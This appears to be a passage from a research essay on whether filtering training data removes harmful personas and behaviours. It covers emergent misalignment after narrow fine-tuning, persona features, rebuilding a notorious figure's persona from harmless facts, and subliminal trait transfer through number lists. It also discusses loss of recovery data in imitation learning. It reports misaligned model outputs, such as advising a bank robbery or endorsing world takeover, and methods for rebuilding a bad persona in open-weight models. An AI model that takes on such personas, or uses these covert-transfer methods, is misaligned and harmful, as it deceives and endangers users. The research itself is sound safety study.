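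The mixture model can explain some of this. Everything in the conversation counts as evidence, including the model's own replies. Suppose the description of HAL makes the odds 22,000 to 1 in his favor (about 10 nats), and each recipe request and its slightly bland answer together shift the log odds 0.1 nats toward the ordinary assistant. After 100 rounds the odds are even.

But the mixture model does not easily explain why fidelity also declined in the interviews, since a conversation full of HAL's opinions should keep adding evidence for HAL. One possible reason is that the language model pays less attention to the original description as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes this hypothesis to Kenneth Li and others, who in 2024 found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. If they are right, earlier tokens have less influence as the conversation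 grows, whereas the mixture formula does not discount them.

The default persona can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several subjects and tracked how close the model's internal activity stayed to its usual assistant character. It stayed close during coding and writing but moved far away when users discussed emotional problems or asked the model about its own awareness, although nobody was trying to change the persona. The subject of a conversation can thus favor one persona over another without any description of a persona in the prompt.

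Training a model on a persona makes the persona steadier than describing it in a prompt does. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings with language models and measured how recognizable each speaker remained. On average, speakers defined only by a prompt drifted by 0.128 and fine-tuned speakers by 0.080, and fine-tuning reduced the drift in 12 of 18 comparisons. A blackmailer rebuilt from a prompt would therefore probably be less stable than one the model had trained on. This would matter for a scheme that takes months, but little for a single letter.

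### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

Models trained only on old text are a natural test of α = 0. A date cutoff removes more than any persona filter, because it removes both the writing of later kinds of people and the novels, news reports and warnings about them.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. No author in its intended training data had programmed a digital computer. The researchers showed models trained on old text several short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. These models solved far fewer problems than identically designed models trained on the modern web. Their only correct answers were one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function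 that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

The results improved slowly with scale, so larger models may do better. Some of the gap is also unrelated to programming. Scanning errors make old text less useful for training, and talkie did somewhat worse than its modern twin even on general tests without anachronistic questions.

Facts from after the cutoff were even harder to produce. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913. They gave it and several similar models short descriptions of historical events and asked what each event was and when it happened. Strict grading required the right year and correct details beyond the description, while relaxed grading required only the details.

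| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (1930) | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (1900) | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The result for talkie is the most informative, because the other models recalled little even from before their cutoffs. A description of an event gave talkie the information that the event had happened but almost never enabled the model to add correct details. Some of the few successes came from later text that had leaked into the training data. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running publication that the library had dated by its first year. Talkie likewise had knowledge of the United Nations.

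These tests concern skills and facts, and neither team set out to test whether its model could play a person from after the cutoff. A model with a 1930 cutoff would presumably play a computer hacker poorly, since it couldn't describe the machines or methods. It might still get the hacker's greed and secrecy right, because its training data would include accounts of forgers and safecrackers. Even a 1913 cutoff would leave examples of blackmail in the data, because people were blackmailing each other long before then.

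The reverse case also has limits. A modern model is trained on many Victorian letters, but Luo and colleagues argue that asking it to imitate the past is not enough, because modern habits persist in its word choice.

The chat assistant, which no writer before 1931 could have imitated, is the closest thing to a missing persona in these projects. Levine and colleagues created theirs by fine-tuning talkie, first on questions and answers adapted from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar works, and then using Claude to judge how well it followed instructions. Its average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during the second stage. The judge's feedback also introduced some modern habits, and an earlier, smaller version of talkie ended up answering in lists like a web article.

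## Rebuilding a removed persona by brief fine-tuning

A persona that exists only in a prompt tends to fade over a long conversation. Fine-tuning makes it last longer and can also change much more of the model's behavior than the training examples cover.

The mixture of personas offers an explanation. Fine-tuning on an example makes its answer more probable, and it can do so in two ways. It can change how the usual assistant handles requests of that kind, or it can shift weight to personas that would have given the answer anyway. If the weights come from a softmax over scores, a training step changes the score of persona k in proportion to

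rₖ − wₖ, with rₖ = wₖ pₖ(y | x) / p(y | x)

Here wₖ is the weight of persona k, pₖ(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to request x, and p(y | x) is the same probability for the mixture. By Bayes' rule, rₖ is the probability that persona k wrote the answer. A persona therefore gains weight from every example it predicts better than the mixture does.

Suppose a malicious persona has a weight of 0.1% and would hide a security hole in half the programs it writes, while the other personas would do so in 1% of theirs. If a program has such a hole, the probability that the malicious persona wrote it is about 4.8%. If training on such programs keeps shifting weight to this persona, the model also acquires its habits outside programming. Similarly, someone who fine-tuned the letters model on the letters of a landlord who cheats his tenants might get a model that writes blackmail, even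 if none of those letters contained any.

The model could instead learn only to write bad code and otherwise behave as before. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Soligo and others in which models learned general misbehavior more easily than misbehavior confined to one domain.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers about killing people and taking over the world. This broad change after narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

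The harmful answers were a minority. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and others had picked afterward because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the original study. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. The second control is more informative because the code still had security holes. A teacher who supplies a flawed program on request does nothing wrong, so the example is no longer evidence of malice. In the formula, a harmless persona now predicts the answer as well as a malicious one, so the malicious one gains no weight.

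The effect is not universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 programs each, once with secure code and once with insecure code, and repeated everything with a second random seed. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun when trained on insecure code.

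Fine-tuning on insecure code made only two of the 12 models significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became more misaligned with one seed. The misalignment appeared late in training, and stopping at the last checkpoint before it appeared preserved 93% of the code-writing skill on average. Early stopping protects only developers who cause the problem by accident, because someone who wants a bad persona can keep training.

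OpenAI researchers report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) that training GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or any of several other subjects made it more misaligned than training it on insecure code did. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

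### Harmless facts about a notorious man

A careful filter could catch bad code or bad medical advice. But in a later experiment on what they call weird generalization, Betley and others fine-tuned a model on individually harmless biographical facts about a notorious historical figure, and the model adopted his persona. A filter that judged each fact separately would have had no reason to remove any of them.

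The same method works in a prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses it as an attack, with 16 questions and answers for each of 44 characters, including Hitler, Stalin and Marie Curie. The answers cover details like birthplace, hobbies and diet, which identify the person only in combination.

Evidence from harmless facts accumulates quickly. If each fact fits the figure and one in four of the other personas, independently of the other facts, a figure with a starting weight of one in a million reaches even odds after ten facts. After 16, the odds are about 4,300 to 1 in his favor.

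A filter could examine the whole training set instead of single items, and a person who read all 16 answers together might well recognize the man. But this only helps if the company controls fine-tuning on its own servers, because once it has published the parameters, anyone can fine-tune the model without submitting a training set for inspection.

The 16 facts don't include the man's opinions, so the model must have learned those in pretraining. Deleting his speeches and writings from the pretraining data would not prevent this, because biographies and history books connect his birthplace and diet with what he believed and did. If a filter removed those books too, the model could infer little about him beyond the facts themselves.

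### A feature for bad characters

Wang and colleagues looked for what changes inside GPT-4o when it becomes misaligned. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activity as it processed some of its pretraining data. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad answers, steered the model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

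The strongest of these is the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In public web text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other nine features activate on sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice.

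Novelists, reporters and satirists probably wrote much of this text, so a filter that removed only text by malicious authors would leave it in. However, the model did not necessarily learn a feature from the text that activates it most strongly. Wang and colleagues also interpreted the features using a different data set from the one they trained the autoencoder on.

Their explanation of emergent misalignment is similar to the mixture formula. A model learns many personas in pretraining, including bad ones, and fine-tuning amplifies those that make the narrow examples more probable. After training that rewarded insecure code, some of their reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

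Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when only part of the data is bad. When the researchers mixed right and wrong answers in a set of 6,000, health advice caused mild misalignment at 25% wrong answers, and code did so at 75%. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at only 5% wrong answers, when the model still passed the misalignment test.

Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, or at most 140 examples. The misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5%. The model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the health training had mainly stopped the bad behavior from spreading beyond code.

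### How much of the character changes

Li, Dai and colleagues criticize the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They tested misaligned models on 822 real user prompts. They also measured how far each prompt's internal representation was from that of the average training prompt, using the model before the harmful fine-tuning. Answers to more distant prompts tended to be less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

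Models only prompted to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from training data rather than a switch to an evil persona. They also found that rewriting content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

These results are evidence against a complete change of character, but not against a partial one. The mixture weights depend on the prompt, so training can raise a bad persona's weight sharply for prompts like the training examples and only slightly for others. The insecure-code model answered most of the original test questions normally, which also fits a partial change.

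In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether adopting a persona changes what a model internally represents as true. They used probes that distinguish true from false statements by the model's activity, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. One way they created personas was to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each of 15 historical characters, such as Darwin.

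The model played these characters convincingly, but false claims the characters would have believed rose by only 0.05 on the scale. When a tester questioned such a claim, the model defended it 14% of the time. A version with emergent misalignment gave openly misaligned answers to only 6% of test questions. Yet false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and this version defended false claims 56% of the time.

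Training on 300 examples of role-play produced a model that behaved something like an actor, while training on harmful advice changed the model more deeply. The comparison isn't exact, because the false claims differed and the probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model treats it as true. After a more elaborate kind of character training, the model also defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, which is close to the behavior seen in emergent misalignment.

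The distinction matters most if the persona has to affect decisions that nobody framed as part of the role.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Fine-tuning data can be even further removed from a trait than harmless facts are from the person they describe. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and others described in 2025, the data has no visible connection to the trait. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. They remove any output that refers to the trait and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, its answer is often cats. Harmful traits have also passed between models this way, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite Cloud and others for the spread of misalignment.

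Cloud and others explain this by the starting weights, meaning the parameters that teacher and student share before either is fine-tuned. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters, and let the teacher's be θ₀ + d, where d is a small change that includes the love of cats. Near θ₀, the loss for imitating the teacher's outputs is roughly

L(θ) = ½ (θ − θ₀ − d)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀ − d)

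where F is a matrix that measures how much each change in the parameters affects the outputs, and vᵀFv is never negative for any v. The student's first training step, with learning rate η, is then ηFd. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

η dᵀFd ≥ 0

If the student and teacher start from the same weights, then on average, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the outputs are about. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because the same parameter can do different things in the two models.

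Cloud and others found that transfer through numbers mostly failed between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer for cats, dogs or tigers in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two families of open models.

Later experiments have found some transfer between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

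Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated two things that models can share: their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data. They ran thousands of combinations of settings on small base models whose makers had varied the two independently. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded every control student's, and the median increase in the probability of naming it among those students.

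| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can occur without shared starting weights, but it is usually much weaker. In one of the exceptions, a student's preference rose by 61 points even though its starting weights and data order were different.

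Tang and colleagues also found that the preference is transferred partly through how often the teacher starts a list with each number. Lists of random numbers that matched the teacher's only in this respect still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. A filter based on meaning would find nothing in either the teacher's lists or the random ones.

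*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. But Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a model's parameters.

Skills can pass from a teacher model to a student model in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters in words answered 11,000 ordinary requests, and a student trained on those answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. A student from a different model family did not improve.

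Subliminal learning could rebuild a deleted persona only if the teacher model already had the trait. An outsider who had a model that blackmailed people could use it directly instead of training another model on lists of numbers it generated. The risk is greater for a developer who carefully filters human text and then adds synthetic text from another model, as several projects in earlier sections did. Filtering the synthetic text for content might not remove the other model's traits, particularly if both models started from the same weights.

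### Reactivation or reconstruction

None of the experiments described so far removed bad characters from the pretraining data. GPT-4o's pretraining data presumably included thousands of villains, so fine-tuning the model on insecure code may only have reactivated a persona it already had. Reconstructing a persona that a filter had removed might take far more data or might not work at all.

Several findings favor the view that fine-tuning reactivates an existing persona rather than teaching a new one. The six thousand flawed programs used for fine-tuning contain no opinions about ruling the world, so the model's opinions on that must have come from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. They suggest that such a sparse signal works because it draws on something already in the model.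 The change is also easy to reverse, which fits this view because shifting weight between existing personas should take less data than learning a new one.

Some researchers go further and treat the fine-tuning as wearing away safety training, so that older behavior returns. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment declined more, which fits this account, although they caution that those models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions, question by question, and found a correlation of about 0.3 between their harmlessness scores. This accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so the misaligned models had not simply reverted to their pretrained behavior.

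Wang and colleagues also found that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after training on bad examples. This counts against the idea that safety training merely wears off, because this version had little safety training to lose and showed no general malice beforehand. The examples seem to have selected a character that the model could have learned from pretraining text, either whole or in pieces.

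*Alignment Pretraining* is the closest thing to a test on filtered pretraining. It found that removing most text about AI did not consistently protect a model against fine-tuning on bad advice. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, even the model trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI systems recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

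This shows that emergent misalignment probably doesn't depend on stories about evil AI, but not that a model can rebuild a missing persona, because the filter left examples of human wrongdoing in the data, such as dictators in history books who recommend censorship. After filtering, all four models also went through the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples and so gave them more text about harmful behavior to learn from.

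*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining data more directly, but in an artificial world of simple tasks, each with a "good" and a "bad" version. On a hard task, fine-tuning on bad answers spread further when more of the pretraining data had been bad. Relative to the change in the fine-tuned task, the spread grew from about 0.20 to 0.37. The bad share ranged from 32.5% to 100%, so the experiment did not test a share of zero, which is the case that matters for filtering. According to the paper, repeating the experiment in natural language would be prohibitively expensive.

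### An experiment that would settle it

A useful first step would be to test an invented persona, since researchers can be sure that they have removed it from the training data. They could write thousands of documents about a fictional order of clerks who measure everything in feet, never open a letter with a greeting and disapprove of borrowing. They would train one model on a corpus that includes these documents and another on the same corpus without them. They would then fine-tune both models on answers that use feet and check for the other two habits. Only the documents connect the three habits, so fine-tuning on one could bring back the others only by reactivating the persona.

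Malice is harder to test because its parts do belong together. A model could learn from ordinary life that people who cheat in one way often cheat in another, and use this to rebuild a malicious character it had never encountered. Testing that would take four corpora:

- an unfiltered one
- one without text by malicious people
- one without any depiction of malice, including novels, judgments and histories
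- one with an equal amount of comparable but harmless text removed, to show how much damage comes from losing data in general

The researchers would train several models on each corpus and also keep villains out of the post-training data. They would then fine-tune every model on 100, 1,000 and 6,000 pieces of bad car advice and test it on other subjects. If the models trained without text about malice became malicious after about as many examples as the unfiltered models, removing the persona would not have protected them against fine-tuning. If they gave bad car advice but behaved well on other subjects, the narrow examples would have had nothing to reactivate, and reconstruction would have failed with that many examples. A result in between would show how many training examples reconstruction requires.

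The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were large enough to show the effect. At the same cost per model, training three models on each corpus would total about $420,000, a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains commercial models. Building the third corpus would be the hardest part, because the classifiers developers use now would miss much of its politely worded malice.

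## Removing unsafe trajectories and losing the recoveries

Robots, vehicles and software agents can also learn by imitating recorded actions instead of letters and web pages. The training data are trajectories, which are sequences of situations and the actions the demonstrator took in them. In behavior cloning, the simplest method, a model learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. The trained model is called a policy.

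A developer who wants a safe policy can delete the trajectories in which something dangerous happened. The main worry with text was that deleted behavior might come back, but filtering recorded actions can also remove behavior that the policy needs to stay safe.

### How small errors grow

A car that steers slightly wrong ends up slightly out of position, so its next camera image looks a little less like its training images and its next action is more likely to be wrong too. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes an early self-driving car that drifted toward the edge of the road and couldn't recover. The cause is covariate shift, which means that the situations a policy meets when it acts differ from those in its training data.

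Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how expensive this can be. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the policy picks the wrong action with average probability ε in the situations the demonstrator meets. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, we could hope for about εT mistakes. But they do have an effect, and if each step can cost at most 1, the extra cost can grow as

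εT²

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 instead of 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight. The worst case puts all the errors on the first step, with a 10% chance of a mistake there and none at the other 99 steps, which keeps the average error rate at 0.001. If every action after a wrong first step is also wrong, one run in ten costs 100, and the average cost is 10. If mistakes are instead equally likely at every step and the policy never recovers from one, the average cost is about 4.9, so a policy that can't recover does badly even outside the worst case.

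Another theorem by Ross and colleagues shows what limits the damage. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over right afterward. If the policy has error rate ε in the situations it meets itself, its extra cost is at most

uTε

If the demonstrator can undo any mistake at a cost of u = 3, the bound is 0.3. If some mistakes can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is εT² again.

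But ε now covers the situations the policy itself gets into, including those that follow a mistake. To keep ε low, the policy has to match what the demonstrator would do in those situations. It can learn this from recovery demonstrations, which are recorded stretches where the demonstrator gets out of a bad situation.

### What fifty deleted drives contained

Suppose a developer has recordings of 1,000 drives. In 50 of them, the car drifts out of its lane and the driver steers it back. A safety filter flags these 50 drives, and the developer deletes them. The car never leaves its lane in the remaining 950 drives, so the data looks safer but contains no examples of a driver steering back.

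The filter isn't simply wrong, since the 50 drives also show cars leaving the lane, and a policy trained on them might learn to do the same. For illustration, suppose that a policy trained on all the drives has a 0.1% chance of leaving the lane at each step and, once outside, a 20% chance of returning at each step. Suppose also that filtering halves the chance of leaving but reduces the chance of returning to zero. The average number of steps outside the lane is then:

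| Policy | Drive of 100 steps | Drive of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the drives | 0.5 | 5 |
| Trained on the filtered drives | 2.5 | 213 |

The filtered policy leaves the lane half as often as the unfiltered one, but it spends five times as long outside the lane on a short drive and more than forty times as long on a long drive.

Assuming a zero chance of returning is pessimistic, because the policy always outputs some steering angle, and what it learned about bends in the road might happen to turn it the right way. But training doesn't directly constrain how it steers when it needs to return, just as training on harmless letters doesn't directly constrain how a model continues a half-written blackmail letter.

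The developer might not notice the problem before the car is on the road, because a test on held-out drives from the filtered set would include no car outside its lane. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee that a policy will succeed when it acts, and recommends testing the policy on complete tasks.

Robot experiments show how badly a policy can do without recovery data. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained the baseline models only on clean successes, leaving out every failed, clumsy or recovered run. In a simulation of ten two-armed tasks, they held the gripper open for about a second just as the robot tried to grasp something. The success rate of one baseline, π0.5, fell from around 30% to 15%. Most of the remaining successes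 came from opening a laptop and pressing a stapler.

*ExpertGen* (2026) reports a similar test in which random forces pushed the robot's hand. A policy trained by imitation lifted a banana in about 80% of undisturbed trials but in only 1.9% of trials with the pushes. With the pushes, it opened a drawer in 58% of trials.

### Making recoveries without bad drivers

Developers can create recovery examples even if no demonstrator makes a mistake. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an NVIDIA network that learned to steer from a single front camera, with the human driver's steering angle as its only training signal. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), the cars that collected the data also had left and right cameras, whose images looked as if the car had shifted sideways in its lane. The researchers paired each of these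 images with a steering command that would bring the car back to the center.

This method could replace some of what the filter deleted from the 1,000 drives. The training set still contains plenty of returns to the center, even though the driver stays in the lane. The method works because simple geometry gives the right steering command, but there is no similar formula for picking up a cup that has rolled under a table.

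For harder cases, Ross and colleagues proposed asking the demonstrator. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's trajectories.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again and repeat from step 2.

The dataset gradually fills with situations caused by the policy's own mistakes. In theory, after enough rounds, one of the policies has an extra cost of at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve over all the situations visited. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. Cohen and Hutter's imitator also queries the demonstrator, but it keeps doing so for as long as it acts.

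Laskey and colleagues point out that giving all the answers DAgger requires is tedious for people, and that a half-trained policy can take a physical robot into dangerous situations. Their method, DART, adds random noise to the demonstrator's controls during recording. The noise causes small errors, which the demonstrator corrects, so the recording includes the corrections.

They justify this with a bound on how much worse the policy's error is in its own situations than in the demonstrator's. If the error at each step is at most 1, the difference over the whole task is at most

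T √(½ KL(policy‖noisy demonstrator))

This is the direction of the KL divergence that pretraining doesn't control. If the demonstrator always acts the same way, any mistake by the policy makes the divergence infinite and the bound useless. With suitable noise, the demonstrator sometimes makes the same kind of mistake as the policy, so the divergence becomes finite. DART adjusts the noise in rounds to resemble the trained policy's errors.

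Four people used DART to teach a Toyota robot to push objects aside and grasp the one behind them, and the robot performed 62% better on average than with ordinary behavior cloning. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, the noise DART added reduced the demonstrator's score by only 5% during training, while the policies that DAgger ran scored 80% below the demonstrator. However, small disturbances mostly teach recovery from small errors. A driver nudged this way would show how to return from the edge of the lane, but probably not how to get out of a ditch.

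In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that behavior cloning couldn't handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. They had to add bad situations to the data by altering recorded drives, and they also penalized undesirable events during training. The resulting policy handled complex situations in simulation and also drove a real car. A safety filter would have removed the kind of situations they added.

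### Recording recoveries on purpose

Recoveries can be scarce even in robot data that nobody has filtered for safety. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1% of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found that only 3.68% of the episodes contained a recovery and 16.58% contained a correction. It defines a recovery as returning the robot to a familiar earlier state, and a correction as completing the current part of the task. For a robot hanging up a shirt, pulling the hanger back out of a twisted collar is a recovery, and getting it into the collar is a correction.

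In one method, a person watches the policy and takes over when it is about to fail. The person returns the robot to a familiar state and completes the current part of the task, and then the episode ends. Returning to a familiar state is usually easier than finishing from an unfamiliar one, and it gives the policy another try. If each try had a 50% chance of success, independent of the others, at least one of three tries would succeed 87.5% of the time.

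After five hours of data collection, Hu and colleagues' robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of trials. Another group had reached 75% with about 89 hours of data, although with a different robot and setup. In their own laboratory, Hu and colleagues found that their method needed at most half as much data as training on complete demonstrations. A filter that kept only efficient demonstrations would have deleted many of the recoveries, because recoveries undo progress on the task.

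In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what recovery demonstrations add. They trained policies on four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and putting a brush in a cup. They ran each policy 20 times per task from a normal start and 20 times from a state where something had already gone wrong. Some of the training data came from first-person recordings of people doing the tasks with their own hands.

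| Training data | Success from normal starts | Success from failure states |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same, plus 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, plus 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot successes, plus 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The last data set gave 80.0% and 85.0% with a training method designed to transfer the size and timing of human corrections to the robot.

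The policy with 50 robot recoveries may owe some of its gain to having more robot data, because it trained on twice as many robot demonstrations as the first policy, and the main comparison doesn't include a policy trained on 100 robot successes. But the amount of data probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since 300 extra human successes didn't produce a single success from the failure states. Those states resembled the ones in the recovery demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy can recover from a new kind of failure.

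The robot recoveries also raised the success rate on normal starts from 37.5% to 56.3%, which would make sense if policies often make a mistake partway through and then have to recover.

*EgoSteer* (2026) reports that 8.3 hours of DAgger corrections raised a robot hand's average success rate from 22.5% to 62.5%. Its policies also began to recover from failures as the researchers trained them on more video of people using their hands. A robot might therefore learn some recoveries from other sources, much as a language model can learn about blackmail from novels. If so, deleting the 50 drives would damage a policy less if it had already trained on a lot of other driving.

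Newer projects try to collect recoveries with less human work. In *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent practices in a simulated copy of the workstation and develops recovery skills from its failures. It then coordinates four real robot stations and asks a person for help when necessary.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) saved the full simulator state whenever its policy failed, so every recovery episode could start in a situation the policy had really reached. It found that nearly every failure could become a recovery task of 15 to 30 seconds, and the AI model Astra solved every one that was tried. There wasn't enough time or computing power to collect such data for all 100 tasks.

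*Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) adds a test of whether the current policy can continue from the state where a recovery ends. A recovery that leaves the robot in another unfamiliar state would be much less useful.

### Failed runs of software agents

Developers often train language-model agents on runs by a stronger model, such as a series of commands to find and fix a bug. According to *FailForge* (2026), most projects that train coding agents this way keep only the runs that pass a final check. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) also describes discarding failed runs as routine, and proposes relabeling them as demonstrations of other goals.

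Keeping only successful runs is less damaging than the filter for the 1,000 drives, because a successful run can include mistakes as long as the agent recovers from them. But *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, warns that this filtering can remove the examples an agent needs to learn diagnosis and adaptation, such as failed installations and decisions to undo a change.

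Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts to fix software problems. A separate critic model marked steps that hindered progress. In some versions, the researchers excluded these steps from the training loss, as Rathi and Radford did with medical tokens, so that the fine-tuned model could learn what to do after a faulty step without learning to make it.

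| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 7.0% |
| Failed runs | 28.5% |
| Failed runs, faulty steps masked | 29.7% |
| Successful runs | 30.9% |
| Both kinds | 28.5% |
| Both kinds, faulty steps masked in the failed runs | 32.2% |
| Both kinds, faulty steps masked in all runs | 29.4% |

Training only on failed runs worked nearly as well as training only on successful ones. The critic marked about 7% of the steps in failed runs as harmful, so a filter that removes those runs seems to discard mostly decent work. The true share of harmful steps is probably higher, because the critic found only 28% of the harmful steps in a sample that people had labeled. When the researchers read 20 runs themselves, they found that up to 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes.

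Deleting the failed runs worked better than keeping them whole, and masking their faulty steps worked better still, though by only 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). The masked data set contained twice as many runs as the set of successful runs, so the extra data may account for some of that gain.

More cleaning sometimes made the result worse. When Slinko and colleagues also masked the faulty steps in successful runs, the result fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. They don't explain the drop. The critic compared each step with the shortest correct path, so it may have marked detours that the agent needed to find out what was wrong. In the labeled sample, about 40% of the steps it marked as harmful weren't harmful.

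*WEFT* (2026) divides a long job into small tasks and checks each one. If an attempt at a task fails, the system discards it, restores the earlier state and tries again. This saves the successful work that came before the failure. However, the finished trajectory contains only the successful attempts, so an agent can't learn from it how to recover from a failed one.

These projects select runs by whether the agent finished the job, but a filter for safety could have the same effect. Suppose an agent deletes a user's file by mistake, restores it from a backup and tells the user what happened. A filter that removes every run in which an agent destroyed data would also remove this example of fixing a mistake and admitting it. An agent trained on the remaining runs could still delete a file by mistake, and it would have seen fewer examples of what to do next.

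### When deletion helps

A poor demonstration teaches a policy bad actions, but it may also show situations that appear nowhere else in the data. Deleting it should help if better demonstrators have been in the same situations, because their good examples remain, but it can do harm if no other demonstrator has.

Each of the 50 deleted drives shows the car drifting out of its lane and the driver steering it back. The other 950 drives show how to stay in the lane, so the drift can be deleted without loss, but only these 50 show how to get back. The developer could therefore delete each recording up to the moment the driver starts to steer back and keep the rest.

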